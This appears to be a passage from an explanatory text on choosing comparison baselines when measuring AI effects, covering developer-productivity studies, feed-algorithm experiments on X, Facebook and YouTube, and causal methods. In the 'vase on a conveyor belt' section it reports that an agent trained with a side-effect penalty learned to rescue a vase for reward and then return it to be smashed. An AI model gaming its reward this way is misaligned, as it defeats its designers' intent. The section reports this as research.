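Outsiders have struggled to check the overall pace of Anthropic's AI R&D. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined internal evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, citing the need to keep information from other AI developers. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled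 the matter.

More public evidence comes from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers there. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, because many apparent non-users at the time of adoption were using AI privately. The table shows their estimates of the combined effect of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended.

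| Outcome | Level relative to no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

An analyst who counted lines of code would conclude that AI had increased output seventeenfold, but counting releases would show an increase of only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human work that AI does not replace, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between one stage's output and the effort that goes into the next, which means that more of one does little to make up for a lack of the other. In their model, if 1% more code would raise the next stage's output by 0.5%, even unlimited code would raise it by only 26% unless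 effort at that stage also increased.

The effect on what people use may be smaller still. The number of new apps rose in most of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. Either the extra apps were poor or users had not found them yet, and the data don't show which.

The comparison developers come from an earlier year, so other changes between the two years could have affected the estimates. Demirer and colleagues found no sign that the groups were already diverging before adoption, which makes this problem less worrying. They did not cover software that companies build only for internal use, so their 30% is not an estimate for a company like Anthropic.

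### Developers' estimates of their own speed

Users know how their work went with AI, but they have to guess how the same work would have gone without it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested how accurate these guesses are. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, the equivalent of a coin flip decided whether they could use AI. The developers had to define the tasks beforehand because AI can lead people to write longer code or split their work into more pieces without achieving more.

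The main outcome was the percentage change in completion time:

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden) − 1

Having AI available increased the time developers took by 19%, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had forecast that AI would reduce their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had reduced it by 20%. Economists and machine learning researchers also predicted reductions, of 39% and 38% respectively.

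Developers could ignore the AI even when the rules allowed it, so the 19% is the effect of having access to AI, like the intention-to-treat estimate for the bank. It applies to early-2025 tools and to people who knew their projects very well, so it is poor evidence of how much AI helps programmers in late 2026. It is better evidence that experienced users can be wrong even about whether AI helps or hinders their own work.

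METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers. METR (2026) reported in February that the ten developers who had taken part in the first experiment took 18% less time on tasks with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no effect.

METR does not trust these estimates, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks in case the coin flip ruled out AI. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks on which developers expected AI to help most, so it probably understates the speedup. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may have made this worse. One developer completed none of the tasks for which the coin flip had ruled out AI.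 Dropping tasks after the coin flip undoes the benefit of randomisation, just as uninstalling the browser extension did in the AI Mode group. METR thinks AI probably did speed developers up more by early 2026, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much.

Records of use can't easily replace the missing comparison. METR (2026) also examined 5,305 transcripts from seven of its technical staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken without AI, and these estimates were about 1.5 to 13 times the time people actually spent. METR's researcher treated this as a soft upper bound and thought the real gain in productivity was substantially lower.

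One reason for caution is that people choose different tasks when AI makes some of them quick. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken days by hand, but without AI she might not have built it at all. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, it therefore asked about value as well as speed. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median estimates of how much AI multiplied the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2, depending on the question's wording. The speed figure compares tasks done with AI to tasks done without it, while the value figures allow for the possibility that, without AI, people would have spent their time on something more important than a dashboard.

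These are still self-reports, and the sample was far from random, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. METR examined seven respondents who had claimed gains of at least tenfold on two measures of value. It could inspect public work from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Anthropic's March 2026 poll of 130 research staff may also overstate gains. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude as they would have without any AI, and Anthropic itself expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

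For future surveys, METR suggests taking AI tools away from some respondents for a month. If it chose those people at random, it could compare their work with that of the people who kept the tools, instead of asking respondents to imagine working without AI.

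## Compared with what alternative?

METR suggests taking AI tools away from a random group of workers for a month. This would show what people lose when tools they rely on disappear, but not how they would work if the tools had never existed. Some of them may have let old skills lapse, and their employers may have planned projects around the tools. AI can therefore have two real but different effects on the same workers, depending on whether the alternative is a month without the tools or a world where they were never invented.

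The bank's credit model has at least six possible alternatives. Suppose 56% of applicants now get a loan within 30 days. This figure and those below are hypothetical.

| Comparison condition | Applicants with a loan | Effect of the current model | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched off today | 35% | +21 points | What would an outage do? |
| Never introduced | 52% | +4 points | How has the model changed lending since the bank bought it? |
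| Previous version | 55% | +1 point | Did the upgrade matter? |
| A simple rule, such as a minimum income | 57% | −1 point | Does the bank need a model to lend this much? |
| An officer with no scoring tool | 50% | +6 points | How does the model compare with unaided judgement? |
| A credit bureau's score, which the bank would otherwise buy | 54% | +2 points | What would change if the bank cancelled the contract? |

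Switching the model off today would have the largest effect because the bank dismissed half its loan officers after buying it, so files would pile up. If the bank had never bought the model, it would still have those officers and its old scorecard. The model's supplier can truthfully advertise a gain of 21 points, even though the bank would lend to more people if it used a minimum-income rule instead.

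The bank could test five of these alternatives next week by random assignment, but not "never introduced", which would require changing the past. People often mean this alternative when they ask how an AI system has affected them.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023 the social network X, formerly Twitter, let users choose between two feeds. The "Following" tab listed posts from the accounts a user followed, newest first. The "For you" tab, which was the default, used an algorithm that reordered these posts, hid some and added posts from other accounts. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) used this choice to run two experiments at once, without X's cooperation.

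The polling company YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month. In a first survey in July 2023, 76% said they had been using the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one. A random draw then assigned each person to one of the two feeds with equal probability, regardless of which one they had used before. Participants received a few dollars for staying on the assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 of them completed the final survey.

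This produced four groups. The last row of the table covers only the 2,387 people whose lists of followed accounts the researchers could collect.

| | Chronological throughout | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm throughout | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy priorities shared with Republicans | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Considered the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
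| Negative towards Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Among people who had been on the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on raised emphasis on Republican priorities, such as immigration and crime, by 4.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 8.7). It raised opposition to the Trump investigations by 5.5 points (0.8 to 10.2) and negative views of Zelensky by 7.4 points (1.8 to 13.0). Among people who had been on the algorithmic feed, switching it off changed each measure by about one point or less, and none of these changes was statistically distinguishable from zero.

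These are intention-to-treat effects. About 85% of participants said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time, and adjusting for non-compliance made little difference. Neither switch detectably changed which party people identified with or their affective polarisation, meaning how much more warmly they felt towards their own party than towards the other. The shift in attitudes seems to have come mostly from Republicans and Independents, although the sample was too small to test this reliably.

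A significant result next to a non-significant one does not prove that the two differ. Gauthier and colleagues also combined all their questions on policy and current events into one index, and switching the algorithm on moved people 0.124 standard deviations in the conservative direction. If switching it off reversed this effect, the second estimate should have been near −0.124. It was +0.017, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.03 to +0.06 implied by the published P value. Given the uncertainty in both estimates, they are about 2.9 standard errors away from being equal and opposite, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

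### Why "off now" is not "never on"

The researchers' explanation is that the algorithm changed whom people followed. For some participants, a browser extension recorded the first 100 posts in each feed. Political activists wrote 27.3% of the posts in the algorithmic feed and 21.5% in the chronological one. Conservative posts made up 17.1% and 14.6%, respectively. People who switched the algorithm on came across more activists, and some began to follow conservative ones. Posts from followed accounts also appear in the chronological feed, so users keep seeing them after turning the algorithm off.

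The best evidence for this is that seven weeks of the algorithm changed what users would see with it turned off. At the end of the study, Gauthier and colleagues looked at what participants saw, or would have seen, in chronological order. Among those who had started on the chronological feed, people assigned to the algorithm now had 60% more posts from conservative accounts in their *chronological* feed than people who had never switched. No such difference existed before the experiment.

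To put this in terms of potential outcomes, let Y(past, present) be a person's attitude given the feed she used before July 2023 and the feed she used during the study. Then:

Y(on, on) − Y(off, off) = [Y(on, on) − Y(on, off)] + [Y(on, off) − Y(off, off)]

The left-hand side is the effect of always having had the algorithm, compared with never having had it. On the right, Y(on, on) − Y(on, off) is the effect of the present feed, and Y(on, off) − Y(off, off) is the effect of past use that remains after the algorithm is switched off. An experiment that switches the algorithm off estimates only the effect of the present feed. Suppose Mia scores 48 on a 100-point scale of conservatism after years on the algorithmic feed, would score 47 after seven weeks without it, and would score 41 if she had never used it. The algorithm has raised her score by one point compared with switching it off now,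 and by seven points compared with never having had it.

The researchers randomly assigned people's feeds during the study but not before it, and this is the main weakness of the explanation. The people who started on the chronological feed had actively chosen it, and they were slightly older, better educated and more likely to use X for hard news. The asymmetry remained when the researchers reweighted the groups to match on such traits, but they accept that an unmeasured trait, such as a desire for control, could affect both which feed people choose and how they react to a new one. Researchers could settle the matter by switching the algorithm on for a random group and later switching it off for a random half of that group.

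Some users who kept the chronological feed throughout the experiment may have tried the algorithm earlier and switched it off, since Twitter introduced it in 2016. Celia Díaz Catalán of the Complutense University of Madrid, one of the outside experts in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), said that the experiment does not show how the algorithm would affect someone new to the platform, and that nobody knows whether the effect lasts, grows or fades over longer periods.

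### The null result from Facebook and Instagram

Before the X experiment, the best-known evidence on feed algorithms suggested that they had little political effect. In a study published in *Science* in 2023, Guess and colleagues worked with Facebook's owner, Meta, to give a random group of consenting users a reverse-chronological feed from 24 September to 23 December 2020, around the US presidential election. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw noticeably different content, but their political attitudes did not detectably change. The experiment was large enough to detect even a small shift in affective polarisation, of about 0.03 standard deviations.

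Most of these users already had the algorithmic feed, so the experiment corresponds to the "switched off" group on X, where Gauthier and colleagues also found no political effect. Andy Guess, one of the experiment's lead authors, pointed out in an interview with Grossmann (2023), *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, that three months is long for an experiment but short compared with the years in which Facebook may already have shaped people's opinions.

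The X result leaves two possible explanations for why switching off Facebook's algorithm in the 2020 experiment didn't change users' politics. The algorithm may have had a lasting effect that the experiment missed, or it may never have influenced anyone's politics. The second explanation is more plausible for Facebook than for X, because political news made up only about 6% of what Facebook users saw, while people visit X for politics. To tell them apart, researchers would have to switch the algorithm on for Facebook users who had not been using it, and few such people exist.

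Even that would not show what society would be like if feed algorithms had never been introduced. An experiment on individuals leaves their friends, newspapers and politicians as they are, and these may also have adapted to the algorithm. For this reason, *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues that randomised trials, like observational studies, rely on assumptions that social media can easily violate when the outcome is a change in a whole society.

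### When the comparison changes during the study

In the 2020 experiment, the group that kept the algorithmic feed served as the comparison for the group that lost it. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to that feed during the study, which the 2023 article did not report. Meta designed the changes to make unreliable news less visible after the election. Bagchi and colleagues also found, in separate data from Meta, that the share of news views that went to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% in a period that overlapped with the experiment.

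This matters most for Guess and colleagues' finding that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. With the chronological share set at 100, the algorithmic share was 59.1. If the emergency changes cut the algorithmic share by 24% throughout the study, the ordinary algorithm's share would have been 59.1 / 0.76, or about 78, which is 22% below the chronological feed. If the changes applied only from election day, 3 November, the ordinary algorithm's share would have been about 32% below it. On either assumption, the ordinary algorithm still showed less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, but by a smaller margin than readers of the article would have thought.

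That calculation is rough because the two teams measured different things. Bagchi and colleagues rated news outlets and counted views of their articles, while Guess and colleagues classified posts by whether their author had two or more misinformation reports. The 24% is also only a before-and-after figure, and the public does not know exactly when Meta made most of the changes.

Guess and colleagues acknowledged in the original article that their results might have been different if Meta had been using another ranking system, which partly answers the criticism. Because users were randomly assigned, their result is still a fair estimate of the effect of the chronological feed compared with the feed Meta was running at the time. It is a poor guide to the feed Meta ran in an ordinary month, but many readers took it as evidence about Facebook's algorithm in general. The criticism undermines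 that general reading, but it gives little reason to think that the null result on attitudes was wrong for the autumn of 2020.

Bagchi and colleagues add that platforms, unlike researchers, don't register their plans in advance, so a company that knows it is being studied could improve its algorithm during the study. The X experiment avoided this risk because the researchers worked without the company. But Gauthier and colleagues concede that X could still have changed its algorithm that summer for its own reasons.

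### Is a chronological feed neutral?

Both experiments used a chronological feed as the alternative, though that isn't necessarily what people would see if nobody interfered. Guess gave Grossmann practical reasons for choosing it. The rule is simple, people understand it, and Facebook and Twitter used it before they had engagement-based algorithms. It also became a popular policy proposal while the study was under way.

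A chronological feed also ranks posts, and it favours accounts that post often. On X, news organisations wrote 26.7% of the posts in the chronological feed but only 11.3% of those in the algorithmic one. This difference could be described as the algorithm demoting journalism or as chronological order favouring newsrooms that post all day, and both descriptions fit the figures. On Facebook, the chronological feed contained more political content and almost twice the proportion of material from untrustworthy sources, though that proportion was under 3% in the algorithmic feed. A chronological feed also depends on which accounts a user follows, and on X the algorithm had influenced those choices.

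A legislator who wants to require platforms to offer a chronological option needs this comparison. Someone who wants to know whether social media as a whole affects politics would do better to compare users with people who leave the platform. Gauthier and colleagues cite two experiments of this kind on Facebook. Leaving in 2018 reduced a measure of political polarisation, and leaving during the 2020 election reduced self-reported net votes for Trump, although that result missed the threshold set in advance. An engineer who could adjust the algorithm but not abolish it needs another alternative, such as the same feed with hostile partisan posts moved down. In a separate experiment on X, re-ranking of this kind changed affective polarisation, whereas switching between X's own two feeds had not.

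### A vase on a conveyor belt

Researchers in AI safety face the same choice when they try to stop an AI agent from doing needless damage while it pursues a goal. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, studied agents that learn by trial and error to maximise a reward. At each step, they subtracted a penalty from the reward:

reward − β × d(actual state, baseline state)

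Here d measures how far the world has departed from a baseline, and β sets how much this matters compared with the task. The designers have to specify the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues compared three baselines in small simulated worlds. In one of these worlds, a vase on a conveyor belt breaks if it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off.

The **starting-state baseline** is the world as the agent found it. It works well for the vase, which was intact at the start and stays intact if the agent rescues it. But it gives the wrong result if the belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. If the customer ate the sushi, the world would differ from its starting state, so the agent takes the sushi off the belt to prevent that. As in a simple before-and-after comparison, every later change is counted as the system's effect.

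The **inaction baseline** is the world as it would now be if the agent had done nothing from the beginning. It solves the sushi problem, because the customer would have eaten the sushi in that world too. In the vase world, however, the vase would have broken without the agent, so the rescued vase counts as a deviation from the baseline, and the agent is penalised for as long as the vase survives. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent therefore learned to take the vase off the belt, collect its reward and put the vase back to be smashed, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting. The baseline correctly identifies the rescue as an effect of the agent, but the agent undoes it because the penalty covers good effects as well as bad ones.

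The **stepwise inaction baseline**, which Krakovna and colleagues credit to Turner and colleagues (2019), is the world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action. After the rescue, the vase is off the belt in both worlds, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back. But this baseline can miss delayed effects. Suppose the agent puts a vase onto the belt, and it breaks two steps later. Just after the action, the vase is intact in both the actual world and the baseline. When it breaks, it was already on the belt before the latest step, so it breaks in the baseline too, and comparing the two never shows any damage.

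The remedy is to simulate two futures, one in which the agent puts the vase on the belt and then does nothing more, and one in which it leaves the vase alone and does nothing more. The vase breaks only in the first, so the penalty applies to putting it on the belt. Turner and colleagues compared the two futures at a single later time. Krakovna and colleagues summed the differences over all later steps, giving less weight to distant ones, so that the penalty would include delayed damage whenever it occurred.

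Switching off X's algorithm today and comparing the outcomes would miss its earlier effect on which accounts users follow. Posts from accounts that a user followed because of the algorithm appear whether it is on or off, so they cancel out when a researcher subtracts one outcome from the other. To count them, the researcher would have to compare what happened with what would have happened if the algorithm had been off from the day it first recommended those accounts.

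Doing nothing is not always a harmless baseline either. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent driving a car along a winding road. If the agent did nothing at any moment, the car would crash and coffee would spill on the seats, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling the coffee itself. Following the road would be a better baseline, but designers would need a different baseline for every task. The researchers also had a perfect model of what would happen in their simulated worlds if the agent did nothing, and nobody has such a model of X's users or a bank's loan officers.

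### Novices with the internet

When a new tool replaces an older one, the older tool is often the most useful comparison. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues studied whether large language models help beginners do laboratory work. This matters for safety because the same assistance could help someone who wanted to misuse biology. They randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

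The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 and consisted of 39 four-hour sessions. Participants received little guidance. They could read discussion forums but not post on them, and the researchers blocked email and messaging apps so that nobody could ask an expert for help. Those with access to the models could switch between them or use several at once.

The difference between the groups measures what access to language models adds for a beginner who already has the internet, not how much the models help compared with no help at all. Suppose that, out of every 100 novices, 5 would complete a task with neither tool, 40 with the internet alone, 38 with a language model alone and 45 with both. The model would raise completions by 5 among people who have the internet and by 33 among people who have neither tool. A trial like this one would detect only the smaller effect, which is usually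 the relevant one for judging risk because anyone who can reach a chatbot can also reach a search engine.

The comparison fits other decisions less well. A company deciding whether to release another model needs to know what that model would add for people who can already use its competitors' models. That effect could be close to zero even if language models as a group made a large difference. The trial also doesn't show how much the models would help someone who can consult an experienced colleague. That person might gain less because the colleague can answer the same questions, or more because the colleague can spot the models' mistakes.

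The models in the trial ran without safety classifiers, the filters companies use to detect and block dangerous requests, so the result concerns what the models could contribute without that protection. To find out how much the filters reduce the help a novice gets, researchers would need a third group that used the same models with the filters on.

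## Did the algorithm or the user decide what was seen?

Choosing a comparison condition is not enough to determine how much of a person's feed is due to the algorithm. A post reaches Mia's screen only if someone has written it, the platform treats it as a candidate for her feed, and the algorithm ranks it high enough for her to scroll to it. The candidates depend partly on whom she follows, what she searches for and what she has clicked on before.

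Past rankings influence those choices, as the experiment with X's two feeds suggested, and the choices influence later rankings. If Mia sees a commentator's latest post only when she follows him and the algorithm ranks it highly, changing either condition would remove the post from her screen. Since the result depends on both, it would mean little to call it 70% algorithm and 30% user. Researchers instead vary one part of the process and hold as much of the rest fixed as they can, and their answer depends on which part they vary.

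### Amplification ratio and lift

Two measures compare exposure under an algorithm with exposure under a comparison feed. If a is the share of posts on some topic in the algorithmic feed, and c is the share in the comparison feed, then:

amplification ratio = a / c

lift = a − c

Studies usually report the ratio as a percentage change, (a/c − 1) × 100%, so 0% means equal exposure and 100% means double.

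A rare topic can have a large ratio and a tiny lift. Suppose one post in 10,000 is about beekeeping in the chronological feed, compared with five in 10,000 in the algorithmic feed. The ratio is 5, or +400%, but the lift is only 0.04 percentage points. Someone who reads 100 posts a day would see one extra beekeeping post every 25 days.

The same thing happens with real data. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) compared X's algorithmic "For you" feed with its chronological "Following" feed. The lifts in the last column are calculated from the other two columns.

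| Posts | Share of chronological feed | Amplification ratio | Lift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% | +5.4 |
| Polarising | 14.0% | +32.3% | +4.5 |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | +3.5 |
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | +1.5 |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1% (not significant) | −0.4 |

Toxic posts have the largest ratio, but the algorithm adds over three times as many political posts as toxic ones. When Morosini and colleagues averaged by account and day instead, the lift for toxic posts was somewhat smaller, at 1.15 points. They used lifts rather than ratios for that analysis because many accounts saw no toxic posts in the chronological feed on a given day, so computing a ratio would have meant dividing by zero.

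Huszár, Hardt and colleagues (2021) introduced the amplification ratio in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*. When Twitter began personalising its home timeline in 2016, it kept a random 1% of accounts on the chronological version. These users had never had a ranked timeline, so they resemble the "never on" group missing from the later feed experiments on X and Facebook, although this study measured what users saw rather than their opinions.

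The outcome was reach, the number of people who encountered at least one tweet from a given set. Between April and August 2020, ranking raised the reach of Canada's Conservatives by 167% and that of its Liberals by 43%. In the United Kingdom, the figures were 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour. The main right-wing party had the significantly larger increase in six of the seven countries, with Germany the exception. All parties can gain reach at once because ranked timelines also bring in tweets from accounts that people don't follow, whereas the feed shares that Morosini and colleagues measured have to add up to 100%.

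When Huszár and colleagues calculated a ratio for each politician separately, they found no association with party. Parties can have different ratios even when their politicians' individual ratios are the same, because politicians' audiences can overlap. For example, two parties might each have two politicians who both reach the same 10 people on chronological timelines. If each politician reaches 20 people on ranked timelines, every individual ratio is +100%. But the first party's reach only doubles if its politicians reach the same 20 people, while the second party's reach quadruples, a ratio of +300%, if its politicians reach two separate groups of 20.

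The users on chronological timelines still got recommendations elsewhere on Twitter, such as accounts to follow, and saw tweets shared by people with ranked timelines. Huszár and colleagues expect this spillover to make the two groups look more alike, so their ratios probably understate the effect. The experiment measures the effect of switching off one of Twitter's algorithms for one person while nearly everyone else keeps it.

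Other studies use "amplification" for different comparisons. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) measures a lift, subtracting the number of an author's tweets in people's chronological timelines from the number in their algorithmic ones. Elon Musk came far ahead of every other account on this measure. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024) compares the timelines of left-leaning or right-leaning test accounts with those of politically balanced ones. A politician with a high figure in that study appears more often for one side's accounts than for balanced ones, but could still appear less often than in a chronological timeline.

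### Bots that copy a viewer and then follow recommendations

Browsing records show which YouTube videos people watched, but not what they would have watched by following its recommendations. A bot that always clicks on recommendations can show this. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) combines browsing records with such bots.

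The researchers chose 125 viewing histories, each a sequence of 120 videos that an American had watched between October 2021 and December 2022. The sample included many more heavy viewers of far-right content than a random one would. For each history, four bots watched the first 60 videos, so YouTube had the same information about all four. One bot then watched the person's next 60 videos. Of the other three, one clicked on the top "up next" video each time, one on a random video from the sidebar and one on a random video from the homepage.

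On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those watched by the bots that copied real people. The difference was small for centrist viewers and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right content. Each extra far-right video among the first 60 widened the gap with the "up next" bot by about 0.003 on the study's partisanship scale, so 20 extra videos would widen it by about 0.06, or three-quarters of a standard deviation.

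In a second experiment, bots switched from a far-right viewer's history to a centrist's. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 videos, but a few were still on the homepage after 90.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues concluded that people's own preferences mostly determine what they watch, and that recommendations have, if anything, a moderating role. But the study compared people's real viewing with what they would see if they always followed the recommendations, and neither is YouTube without recommendations. The real viewers could click on recommendations all along, so earlier ones may have helped form the preferences that the study counts as the viewers' own.

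Clicking at random can also hide an effect on people who choose selectively. If a sidebar contains 28 moderate videos and two extreme ones, a bot that clicks at random will nearly always pick a moderate one. A viewer drawn to extreme videos will pick an extreme one, which he might never have found without the sidebar. The experiment is good evidence that letting YouTube choose did not, on average, lead viewers to more extreme videos in early 2023. It is much weaker evidence about people who look for such videos, and it can't test the algorithm YouTube used before its changes in 2019.

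### Moving hostile posts in a live feed

A browser extension can change the ranking for real people on their own accounts. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues did this on X during the 2024 US presidential campaign and reported the results in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025). According to their preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), the extension intercepted posts from the "For you" feed before they appeared. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. The study set a threshold of four attitudes, and I will call posts that met it hostile.

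Hostile posts in this sense made up about 10.6% of what participants saw before the experiment changed anything. The 1,256 participants used the extension for ten days, and it left their feeds alone for the first three. After that, chance decided whose feeds it changed:

- In one experiment, it pushed hostile posts far down the feed. Exposure to them fell by 91.2% relative to people whose feeds stayed as they were. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants ended up 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06).
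- In the other, it inserted extra hostile posts. Exposure rose by 23.1%, and participants ended up 2.48 degrees cooler (0.17 to 4.79).

From the 10.6% starting point, these ratios correspond to changes of roughly −9.7 and +2.4 percentage points. The first intervention therefore changed the feed about four times as much as the second but had an effect of similar size. The confidence intervals are too wide to tell whether an added post has a larger effect than a demoted one.

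Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that they had not removed anything, and people who scrolled far enough still reached the demoted posts. But the second experiment also added posts, which the researchers took from other participants' feeds because they had no access to X's full stock.

Both experiments used X's own algorithmic feed as the comparison condition, so they show that ranking can influence how people feel about the other party, but not how much X's ranking had already influenced those feelings. Piccardi and colleagues took their final measurement the day after the experiment, so they don't know how long the effect lasts. By then, they could no longer detect the changes in anger and sadness they had found while people were scrolling.

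### AI agents with altered profiles

A 25-year-old and a 55-year-old may see different posts because the platform responds to their ages or because they click on different things. To separate these explanations, Morosini and colleagues used AI agents whose apparent age they could change without changing how the agents chose what to click on.

The researchers wrote 14 personas, each describing a person's background and politics, and ran 80 X accounts for each persona from 5 to 28 November 2024. The language model GPT-4o read every post and decided, based on the persona, whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. For each persona, 20 randomly chosen accounts had a profile that matched it. The other 60 were split into three groups of 20, each with one mismatch: a different birth date, a display name suggesting another gender, or an internet address in another place.

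The comparison uses two profiles whose agents had the same instructions. The agents could still act differently once X showed them different posts, and any such difference counts as part of the effect.

Averaged over all personas, the profile changes made little difference. Only two of 18 estimates were statistically significant, and neither was after correcting for the number of tests. But when Morosini and colleagues allowed the effect to differ between personas, they could reject the hypothesis of no effect for all six kinds of content they measured. Of 252 separate estimates, 26 were significant, about twice as many as expected by chance. The same profile change raised exposure for some personas and lowered it for others, so the effects largely cancelled out, as they did for the ten loan applicants. The researchers treat the results for particular personas as exploratory because each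 group had only 20 accounts.

Every account also browsed both of X's feeds, which produced the ratios in the table above. The algorithm raised the share of right-leaning posts by 22.3% for left-leaning agents and by 24.5% for right-leaning ones. If it had only been giving users what they liked, the increase for left-leaning agents should have been much smaller. However, the accounts ran in the weeks after Donald Trump won the election, when right-leaning posts may have been unusually popular.

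The "For you" feed includes posts from accounts the agent doesn't follow, so the ratios reflect both a larger supply of posts and the effect of ranking. X also influenced the "Following" feed, because the agents had picked their first accounts from a page of X's suggestions. All the agents' accounts were new, and X may rely more on profiles when an account has little history. GPT-4o may also click on different posts than the people it imitates would.

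### Items the system could have shown

Bots, extensions and agents all require a purpose-built experiment. Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026), in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, point out that many AI systems already run tiny experiments, because they choose partly at random what to show or write. Their method has four steps:

1. The system has at least two candidates for a user and picks one at random.
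2. It logs the item it showed, the user's response, an item it could have shown instead, and how likely each of the two was.
3. The analyst keeps only the pairs that differ in the feature of interest.
4. Among those pairs, the analyst compares users who saw the item with the feature with users who saw the item without it.

One of their examples is a language model that writes pitches asking people to fund a loan. The analyst wants to know whether concrete pitches work better than vague ones. With invented numbers for 1,000 lenders, the log might look like this:

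| The two candidates | Funded after a concrete pitch | Funded after a vague pitch |
|---|---|---|
| Both concrete | 240 of 400 | none shown |
| Both vague | none shown | 80 of 400 |
| One of each | 45 of 100 | 40 of 100 |

Among all lenders, 57% of those who saw a concrete pitch funded the loan, compared with 24% of those who saw a vague one. Most of this 33-point gap exists because the system writes concrete pitches for lenders who are more likely to fund loans anyway. Among lenders who could have seen either kind, the difference is 5 points. The analyst doesn't need to know why some lenders are more likely to fund loans, because the random pick is unrelated to those reasons.

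If the system picks the concrete pitch 80% of the time, the analyst gives each response to a vague pitch four times the weight of a response to a concrete one. If it always picks the concrete pitch, the method fails because no one was shown the vague one. Analysts can often have a chatbot generate another answer to an old prompt if the same version of the model is still available. Recommendation systems may change too often for that, so companies have to log the alternatives when the system makes each recommendation.

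This method separates the system's influence from the user's at the random pick. A lender's history may have determined the two candidates, but only the random pick determined which one she saw. The method does not measure the effect of the candidates themselves, and it provides no information about the 800 lenders whose two pitches were of the same kind. Outsiders can use it only if a company keeps the logs and shares them.

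### The ranking system and one feature of what it promotes

Even the 5-point difference may not be an effect of concreteness, because concrete pitches may also tell more of the borrower's story. If the details raise funding by one point and the story by four, showing the concrete pitch raises funding by five points, but adding details to a vague pitch raises it by only one. Athey and colleagues estimate the effect of concrete pitches as the system writes them, including anything else that differs about them. A company needs this estimate to decide whether to show more of those pitches, but a psychologist who wants to know whether details persuade people has to vary the details and keep the story the same.

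The posts that Piccardi and colleagues moved were political as well as hostile. Demoting them probably left less politics in the feed, which may explain some of the warmer feelings.

A ranking system changes many features of a feed at once, so the effect of one feature is a poor guide to the effect of the whole system. In the reranking experiment, each percentage-point increase in hostile posts' share of the feed made people feel about one degree colder towards the other party. Morosini and colleagues found that the share of polarising posts was 4.5 percentage points higher in the "For you" feed than in the "Following" feed. Switching between the two feeds in 2023 had no detectable effect on affective polarisation, although multiplying these figures suggests that the "For you" feed should make people more than four degrees colder. The studies defined hostile content differently and took place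 at different times, which may explain part of the discrepancy. The "For you" feed also adds jokes, sport and strangers' posts and removes a lot of news, and some of those changes could offset the effect of the hostile posts.

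## Did the official follow the machine or decide the same way anyway?
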